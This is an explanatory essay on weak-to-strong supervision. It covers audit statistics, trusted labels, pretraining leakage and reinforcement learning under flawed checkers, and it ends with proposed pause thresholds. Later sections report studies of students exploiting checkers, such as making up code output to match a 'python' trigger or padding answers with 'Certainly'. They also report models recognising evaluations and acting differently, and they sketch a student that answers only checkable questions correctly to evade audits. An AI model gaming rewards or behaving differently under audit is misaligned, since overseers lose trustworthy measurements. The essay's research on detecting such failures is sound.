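Student A and its supervisor are both wrong on 180 of the 1,000 questions. An audit of their disagreements leaves out these questions, so its result would be the same if the two were right every time they agreed. In *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, for example, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro agreed on 257 of 321 medical exam questions. An audit of their disagreements would have missed the 13 shared answers that were wrong.

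If the developer knows the supervisor's accuracy, they can use the audit to calculate the percentage of questions with shared mistakes. A supervisor with 70% accuracy is wrong on 30% of questions. The audit shows that A corrects the supervisor's mistakes on 12% of questions, so it copies them on the other 18%. But if the supervisor's accuracy on these questions were 65%, A would be copying mistakes on 23% of them.

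Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, used this approach for a medical device. Their neural network checks heart recordings from implanted monitors and filters out false alarms. They ran the old and new versions on 4,302 recordings, and experts judged only the 307 on which the versions disagreed. The old version had correctly rejected 72.7% of false alarms in an earlier study. Adding the improvement calculated from the experts' judgments gave an estimate of 87.5% for the new version. On a second set of 1,372 recordings, all judged by experts, the new version scored 88.9%.

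The two estimates are close, but the old version scored 81.4% on the second set, almost 9 points above the figure Musgrove and colleagues had assumed. If the old version had done as well on the first set, the same audit would have given the new version about 96%, so the match may be partly luck. A supervisor's accuracy can shift in the same way between the questions a developer measured it on and the questions that matter.

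#### What a random audit of agreed questions adds

The developer can avoid assuming the supervisor's accuracy by also auditing some questions on which the student and supervisor agree. Student A and its supervisor agree on 845 questions and are wrong on 21.3% of them. With 200 audited agreements, the estimate of shared mistakes would be about 18% of all questions, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Combining this estimate with the results from the 200 audited disagreements gives a copied-error rate of 60%, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. So 400 labels are enough to show that A repeats more than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

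The best split of the labels depends on what the developer wants to know. For estimating error rates, *AB/BA analysis* (2022), which concerns software that listens for spoken keywords, recommends the standard rule of labeling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of errors within it. For student A, that means labeling about 63 disagreements and 337 agreements. This would lower the standard error of A's accuracy from 2.5 points to 2.1 but raise that of its gain from 0.9 points to 1.6.

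Labels for questions on which two models agree also matter if a developer plans to accept only a model's most confident answers. For example, two models might give the same answers to two questions, with one model more confident in the first answer and the other more confident in the second. If only the first answer is wrong, the second model has the better confidence ranking, but the developer needs a label for one of these questions to find that out. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared models on nine datasets under 108 conditions. Labels for the questions on which the models disagreed always settled which model was more accurate, but never which had the better confidence ranking. Settling the ranking required labels for 56% to 57% of the questions on average.

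#### Limits on the ceiling

Neither audit gives the ceiling that PGR requires, but the developer could use some audited labels to fine-tune a separate copy of the strong model. If that copy reaches 82%, the ceiling is presumably at least that high, and PGR for student A is at most 8.5 / 12, or 0.71. The lower limit from earlier was 0.28, so the range is still wide. Labels used for training also can't be used for the audit. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) addresses tasks where each high-quality label costs orders of magnitude more than a dollar, so the developer may not be able to afford enough labels for both.

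### How many labels settle a decision?

Li and Cai derive how many clean labels a developer needs to tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Up to a constant factor, the number is:

(σ / γ)² × log(1/δ)

Here σ measures the noise in the labels, γ is how far the true gain is from zero, and δ is the acceptable chance of getting the answer wrong. Halving γ quadruples the number of labels needed, while lowering δ adds relatively few. The difficulty of the task affects the number only through σ and γ. In the earlier example of two worlds with identical unlabeled data, one noise-free label would be enough to tell them apart.

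The same pattern holds for yes-or-no answers. A student has improved on its supervisor if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. For student A, a standard bound shows that auditing about 20 disagreements is enough to reach the right verdict with 95% probability. If student A were right in only 55% of its disagreements, the same bound would require auditing about 600.

Judging several supervisors at once takes more labels, but the number of labels grows more slowly than the number of supervisors. Li and Cai simulated between 2 and 256 supervisors and required every verdict to be right at least 90% of the time. When all the verdicts depended on the same unknown quantity, between 100 and 110 labels were enough however many supervisors there were. When they depended on unrelated quantities, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

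Clean labels can also be used to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. The expected loss from imperfect weights is proportional to σ²d / n, where n is the number of clean labels and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. If the developer knows exactly how the supervisors learned, d can be smaller. These results cover only squared error and students that depend linearly on their labels, and all the experiments use artificial data. The numbers are therefore only a rough guide for language models.

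A random audit can also miss rare problems. If a type of question makes up a share r of the data, the chance that n random labels include none of that type is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a security hole that appears in one program in a thousand, a sample of 200 would include no example of it 82% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 3,000 labels. Li and Cai show that such gaps can account for most of the loss when rare cases have large errors. Developers can search for examples of a mistake they already suspect, but only a random audit protects against types of mistake nobody has thought of.

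### Learning which weak labels to trust

So far, each trusted label has shown whether one answer was right. A developer can also use trusted labels to train a model that predicts which other answers are right.

*Trust Functions* does this for the supervisor's answers, using the network mentioned earlier, which reads the supervisor's activations. It trains the network on questions with known answers, then uses it to score the supervisor's answers to new questions. The student learns only from the highest-scoring answers.

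On five multiple-choice datasets, a supervisor with 1 billion parameters averaged 43.1%. A student with 13 billion scored 73.8% without training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 80.9% after training on the trusted ones. Training on ground truth gave 81.2%. PGR would be 0.83 for the random labels and 0.99 for the trusted ones. The 0.83 overstates the benefit of training on random labels, because the untrained student was already far ahead of its supervisor. The paper instead measures improvement from the untrained student. By that measure, training on the random labels achieved 12% of the gain from training on ground truth, and training on the trusted labels achieved 96%.

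Results varied more on chess puzzles. With the same supervisor and student, the trusted labels recovered 76% of the improvement. In the Qwen3 family, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with the official answers.

These networks learned from more than a few labels. The one for multiple-choice questions used about 100,000 from a separate exam dataset. On chess, the network scored a correct answer above a wrong one 76% of the time with 100 labels, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000, where guessing would give 50%. A network trained on one multiple-choice dataset worked well on others, but one trained on chess scored the correct answer higher only 55.6% of the time on multiple-choice questions. A developer would therefore need trusted labels for a task much like the one that nobody can grade.

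The developer also has to decide how high a score is high enough. *Trust Functions* does this with a small audited set from the target task, using an upper limit on the share of wrong labels above a given threshold:

share found wrong + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of audited labels above the threshold. If 5% of them are wrong, the developer needs about 600 audited labels to be 95% confident that the true share of wrong labels is below 10%. In the paper's example, a 10% target meant keeping 16.1% of the weak labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. The formula holds for a threshold chosen in advance, so the guarantee is weaker if the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the most convenient one.

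#### Asking what the student already knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) uses trusted labels to learn when the strong model doesn't need its supervisor's labels. The strong model answers science questions with known answers, and a classifier built on the same model learns to predict which questions it gets right. On the target task, the strong model trains on its own answer whenever the classifier gives that answer more than an 80% chance of being right. For the remaining questions, it trains on the weak labels, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The method doesn't need the supervisor's activations, so it is suitable for human supervisors.

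| PGR with a GPT-2 supervisor and a Qwen-14B student | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| Commonsense reading questions | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Selective training also did best with a stronger supervisor, though on the yes-or-no questions it beat one alternative loss by only 0.06 points of accuracy. Most of the gap remained on two of the three tasks.

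The classifier became less reliable as the target task moved further from the science questions it was trained on. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, it scored 0.89 on other science questions, about 0.8 on the two reading tasks, and 0.64 on a harder test of commonsense reasoning. On grade-school math it scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, although a classifier trained on math reached 0.69. Lang and colleagues describe the transfer as promising overall. The math result is still a warning for developers, because the classifier gave no useful information about the model's knowledge on a task that was both harder and different.

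### Where trusted labels come from

A panel of experts is the most obvious source of trusted labels. Experts are expensive and sometimes wrong, but occasional random errors have a limited effect on the measurement. If the panel misjudged 5% of the disagreements at random, student A's measured gain would shrink by a tenth, from 8.5 points to about 7.7.

Some questions can be answered only once the outcome is known. The forecasting tests described earlier could score models because the events had already happened. But some outcomes never become visible. If attackers exploit a program, its developer learns that the code was unsafe, but a program that is never exploited may still have a flaw.

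With machine-checked proofs, no human has to judge the answer. A program called a proof assistant verifies every step, so the label can be trusted even if no person understands the proof. But someone still has to write the claim in a formal language, and a proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes what the user wanted.

Chess engines play a similar role in experiments, because they can grade moves that most people can't. *Trust Functions* used the engine Stockfish to examine supervisor moves that the puzzle dataset marked as wrong but the trust network had accepted. Stockfish rated many of them above the official answer. Replacing these moves with the official ones made students at all four sizes slightly less accurate. A label treated as ground truth may therefore be only one of several good answers.

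### Can easier questions stand in for hard ones?

The trusted labels that take the least effort to collect are answers to questions people find easy. A developer could train or test the student on these and assume the result carries over to harder questions.

In the OpenAI chess experiment described earlier, training on easy puzzles didn't help with those rated 2000 or higher. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for the training puzzles between 800 and 1300, and the models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or more. A developer who could check only puzzles up to 1500 would have seen steady improvement and no sign of trouble on the hardest ones.

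On language tasks, the same team asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and used many such comparisons to rank the questions in each dataset by difficulty. Models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% generalized very well. But the rankings were noisy, and GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even when they were easy for small models. Some of the "easy" training sets may therefore have contained hard questions.

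In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rated the difficulty of questions by how thousands of language models had done on them. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time. Models usually improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on. They improved less on more distant levels, and sometimes did worse there than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, training on the easiest tenth of questions helped with nearby levels but not with the harder half.

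Difficulty for people was also a poor guide to difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of math problems and −0.08 on another. This makes it hard to predict how a model will do on questions people can't judge. Some of those questions may be easy for the model, in which case good results could carry over better than the human ratings suggest.

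The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 small graph problems and tested them on larger ones. Plain supervised fine-tuning was the only method that didn't improve results on the harder problems. A form of reinforcement learning helped most, though accuracy still declined as the problems grew. Most weak-to-strong experiments use supervised fine-tuning, so the more pessimistic results are probably the closer comparison.

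### The questions that nobody can check

An audit covers only the questions whose right answers someone can establish. Mistakes copied from the weak labels are probably most common among the other questions, because whatever makes a question hard for the auditors is likely to have misled the people who supplied those labels too.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are too hard to audit, student A agrees with its supervisor on all 200, and 100 of its 180 copied mistakes are among them. Of the 645 agreements that people can check, 12.4% are shared errors. A developer who applied that rate to all 845 agreements would expect about 105 copied mistakes instead of 180. Without assumptions about the unchecked questions, the audit shows only that the number is between 80 and 280, and more labels for the checkable questions can't narrow that range.

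The audit can also be wrong about questions that people think they can check. If the panel shares a misconception with the supervisor, it will mark a student right for copying the mistake and wrong for correcting it. Suppose this happens on 40 of the 120 questions where A is right and its supervisor is wrong. The panel would then find A right in 80 of 155 disagreements, and the measured gain would fall from 8.5 points to 0.5. A developer comparing A with a student that also copied those 40 mistakes would find no gain from A's corrections and might choose the other student.

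## Would the same signs appear when a superhuman model is trained?

In nearly every experiment so far, the student learned a task that people can already do, was trained on a fixed set of labels, and had no reason to notice that anyone was testing it. By contrast, a superhuman model's training text may not contain the answers it has to give, its developers would train it largely by reinforcement learning, and it would probably recognize many tests. Some of these differences could make a failing student look successful.

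### Answers the student has already seen

The text that language models learn from includes good human work on almost every task in these experiments. A student that corrects its supervisor on a science question may have learned the answer during pretraining, so the weak labels only have to elicit it. Burns and colleagues call this problem "pretraining leakage". Nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability, and a model's knowledge of them could be much harder to elicit. If so, the experiments show a higher PGR and less copying than a developer should expect from a superhuman student.

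Leakage can be large. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a test on MATH-500, a widely used set of math problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. The Qwen model had evidently seen many of the problems before.

Burns and colleagues tried to exclude leakage with an image experiment in which AlexNet supervised two DINO models pretrained on unlabeled photographs. PGR was 0.578 for one student and 0.415 for the other, so a student can outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining data doesn't include the correct labels. But people took the photographs and chose the categories, and anyone can name what a photograph shows. When Jeon and colleagues later gave the same kind of supervisor unfamiliar photographs and scans, PGR was close to zero. A superhuman task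 would probably be unfamiliar to the supervisor too.

#### Why pretraining matters in theory

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a simplified model in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a space of many dimensions. Pretraining finds the strongest pattern in unlabeled data and starts the student in that direction. Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, which has almost no overlap with the right one (typically about 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions). On tasks with no simple trend to follow, training from there makes no progress, even with correct labels.

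If pretraining starts the student close enough to the right direction, weak labels can bring it closer. Within this region, the theorem says:

pull toward the truth ≥ μ × r² − φ × r

Here r is the student's distance from the right direction, μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull it there, and φ is an upper bound on the bias from the supervisor's errors. The right-hand side is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ. If μ is 0.5 and φ is 0.02, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.04, or about 2 degrees from the right direction. The student therefore improves at first, then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

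The researchers also tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Weak-to-strong training failed with the early versions and worked with later ones, and the change was abrupt. A superhuman model will have had a great deal of pretraining, but that helps with a particular task only if the pretraining covered something like it.

PGR could hide this kind of failure. In the theory, a ceiling model without useful pretraining learns nothing either. Suppose the supervisor scores 70% on yes-or-no questions, while the student and the ceiling model both score 50%. PGR is then −20 / −20 = 1, which looks perfect. An experimenter would notice the problem from the three accuracies, but a developer without ground truth couldn't measure them.

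### When a reward replaces the labels

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, typically several per question. A checker gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The checker takes the supervisor's place and can be a person, another model, an answer key or a set of software tests. Like the supervisor, it can make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, an automated attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

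A developer can no longer count which of the supervisor's wrong labels the student repeats, because there may be no labels to repeat. The closest equivalent to the copied-error rate is the checker's false-positive rate, the share of the student's wrong answers that the checker accepts. If q is the share of answers that are really correct, then:

measured reward = q × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − q) × false-positive rate

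The main sign of failure under reinforcement learning is a measured reward that rises while audited quality stays flat or falls. Suppose 60% of a student's answers are correct, and the checker rejects 10% of the correct ones (its false-negative rate) and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. The measured reward is 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56. If the student then learns to make its wrong answers look right, so that the checker accepts 90% of them, the measured reward rises to 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90, while the true accuracy is still 60%.

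The student's confidence also becomes less informative. Suppose the checker accepts "yes" 60% of the time on some type of question and "no" the other 40%. Training on labels with cross-entropy would bring the student's probability for "yes" to 0.6. Under reinforcement learning, a student that says "yes" 60% of the time gets an average reward of only 0.52, while one that always says "yes" gets 0.60. This pushes the student toward certainty whether the checker accepts "yes" 60% or 99% of the time. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which weakens this effect.

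#### Random and systematic reward errors

As with weak labels, random errors do much less harm than predictable ones. If a checker randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and 80% of correct ones, a correct answer still receives 0.7 more reward on average, so the student learns more slowly but in the right direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with these error rates. Correcting for the known rates brought the models close to the results of training with perfect rewards.

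In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and gave the checker a different fault in each run. With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6%.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually a similar final level |
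| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

The students responded differently to the last two faults, even though the faults look alike. A student could exploit "Certainly" by adding the word before its usual working, but to exploit "python" it began writing computer code and making up the output, so it stopped doing the arithmetic. A checker with a very low false-positive rate at the start could still cause a collapse, because the rate rose as the student learned what the checker accepted. For the checker that accepted near misses, the rate reached almost 100% by about step 50.

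Occasional correct rewards helped only to a limited extent. Gupta and Joshi report that using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the student kept producing the word that triggered the fault.

Checkers that nobody has sabotaged can fail in the same way. In one case from Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, a language model serving as a judge tended to accept answers that began with a typical opening for reasoning. Eventually, 94% of the student's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Another study rewarded whichever answer the student gave most often. Within 260 steps, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48%, while the measured reward kept rising.

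More capable students may make this worse. In one experiment in the survey, a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of those from stronger models. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so the drop came from the models' strength, not from any training to fool the checker.

#### What else could cause the gap

A gap between measured reward and audited quality doesn't always mean that training is harmful. In another surveyed study, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 steps, so the student was not learning to exploit the tests. A gap that widens during training is therefore more worrying than one that stays constant.

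The gap may also appear late. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that an imperfect reward can at first work better than the true one. With enough training, though, true quality levels off sooner than with the true reward and may fall, much as accuracy did in the weak-label experiments.

Measured reward alone can be almost useless as a sign of failure. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong answers for 0% to 90% of their math problems. A Llama model's training reward followed nearly the same curve regardless of how many answers were wrong, because the model could memorize the wrong answers too. Its accuracy on new problems dropped once at least half the answers were wrong.

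Rahman and colleagues suggest watching how quickly the reward levels off, which a developer can do without ground truth. When they trained on eight problems with correct answer keys, the Llama model's reward came within 1% of its maximum after 55 steps, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. But a general-purpose Qwen model took 170 steps and gained 32.1 points, so a developer can't reliably rank models by this speed.

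Pretraining leakage complicates all such comparisons. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, against 29.1 from correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and leakage is only one explanation. Whatever the cause, a student's improvement on a familiar test is weak evidence that its supervision was good.

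### Models that recognize tests

An audit is useful only if the student answers audited questions the same way it answers others. That assumption is becoming less reliable, according to a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on AISI's findings.

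Models seem to have become better at recognizing tests only recently. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reported that older models were close to chance at telling realistic tests from records of real use.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't say how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

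Models can behave worse on a test than in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar real coding work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was about, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test could rank models even though its scores were lower than those from real use.

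That distinction matters for weak-to-strong audits because most of them depend on an absolute number. Suppose a student is right 78.5% of the time in ordinary work, like student A, but 90% of the time when it recognizes an audit. If it recognizes 80% of audited questions, its audited accuracy would be 87.7%. With a supervisor at 70%, the measured gain would be 17.7 points, compared with 8.5 in ordinary work. If the student does worse when it recognizes a test, as OpenAI's models did, the audit could hide a real gain.

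A developer can avoid much of this by choosing the audited questions from real work after the student has answered them, so that nothing in the questions could reveal the audit. Replaying real work is less safe. OpenAI found that models could detect simulations based on real conversations when the simulated responses from software tools were inconsistent.

Even if random selection keeps a capable student from predicting which questions people will check, the student may still be able to tell which ones they can check. It could then answer those correctly and give the supervisor's likely answer to the rest. An audit would not detect this, because it could only cover the checkable questions.

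### What a developer could commit to in advance

OpenAI comes closest to having a rule for responding to signs like these. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI describes counting "misalignment flags" throughout reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. But it doesn't say how many flags would stop a run, and none of the measures it describes tests whether a student has learned its supervisor's mistakes.

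Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The limitations it lists for this argument include that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Either could also make a threshold for weak-to-strong failure unreliable. Anthropic already sets capability thresholds, and the report describes updated ones for automating AI research and for developing biological and chemical weapons.

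A commitment on weak supervision would have to say which sign the developer will measure, on which data, at what threshold, and what happens if the student crosses it. For reinforcement learning, one candidate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the earlier example, where measured reward rose from 0.56 to 0.90 with no change in accuracy, this share rises from about 4% to 40%. A developer could commit to the following:

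- At fixed intervals, auditors check 200 randomly chosen answers that the checker accepted.
- The answers come from new questions, and the auditors don't share the checker's information or instructions.
- If more than 20 of the 200 are wrong, the developer pauses the run.
- The developer then repairs the checker and restarts from the last version that passed.

This rule would stop the run about 97% of the time if 15% of accepted answers were wrong, but almost never if only 4% were. Auditing overall accuracy is much less efficient. To tell a 5-point improvement from none, with a 5% chance of error either way, the developer would need to audit about 2,000 answers at each of two times. The interval between audits also matters, because the student in one of Egashira and colleagues' runs learned to exploit its checker almost completely within 50 steps. Restarting is safer than continuing with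 a repaired checker, because a student may keep a habit that is no longer rewarded.

Some evidence suggests that this measure responds to real failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak model judged medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such rise with a stronger judge.

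#### The case for stating thresholds now

A developer who sees the result before choosing the threshold can usually find a reason to continue, especially after an expensive training run. The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's test for biological risks in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The numbers rose with the new model but didn't trigger the next level of precautions, and the company didn't make clear what number would have.

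Researchers already make such commitments for experiments. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before they had results. They measured where a set of software tests wrongly accepted programs, then checked during training what the student gained from those errors. A developer could likewise commit to a plan before a large run. Even a poorly chosen threshold would give outsiders a record to compare with what happened.

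#### The case that they would mislead

Small models are a weak basis for setting numerical limits. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. In one of those studies, a Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, 4 points below its result with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped. A 35% limit on flipped rewards that worked for the Qwen model would therefore have allowed the run in which the Llama model collapsed.

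Results may not carry over to larger models either. The label-correcting method that did well on small models produced no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, and stronger models may copy human mistakes more readily than the students in these experiments did. A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass as developers choose methods that pass it. The same test score can also mean something different for a new model that recognizes the test.

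These objections apply most strongly to thresholds taken from small-model results, such as a minimum PGR or a maximum error rate for the checker before training. They apply less to a limit on the share of wrong answers among those the checker accepts, because a developer can base that limit on how much harm such answers would do and measure the share on the model in training. The 10% limit in the example is arbitrary, and a developer training a model to find security flaws would need a much lower one. A sample of 200 would be too small to test a 1% limit.
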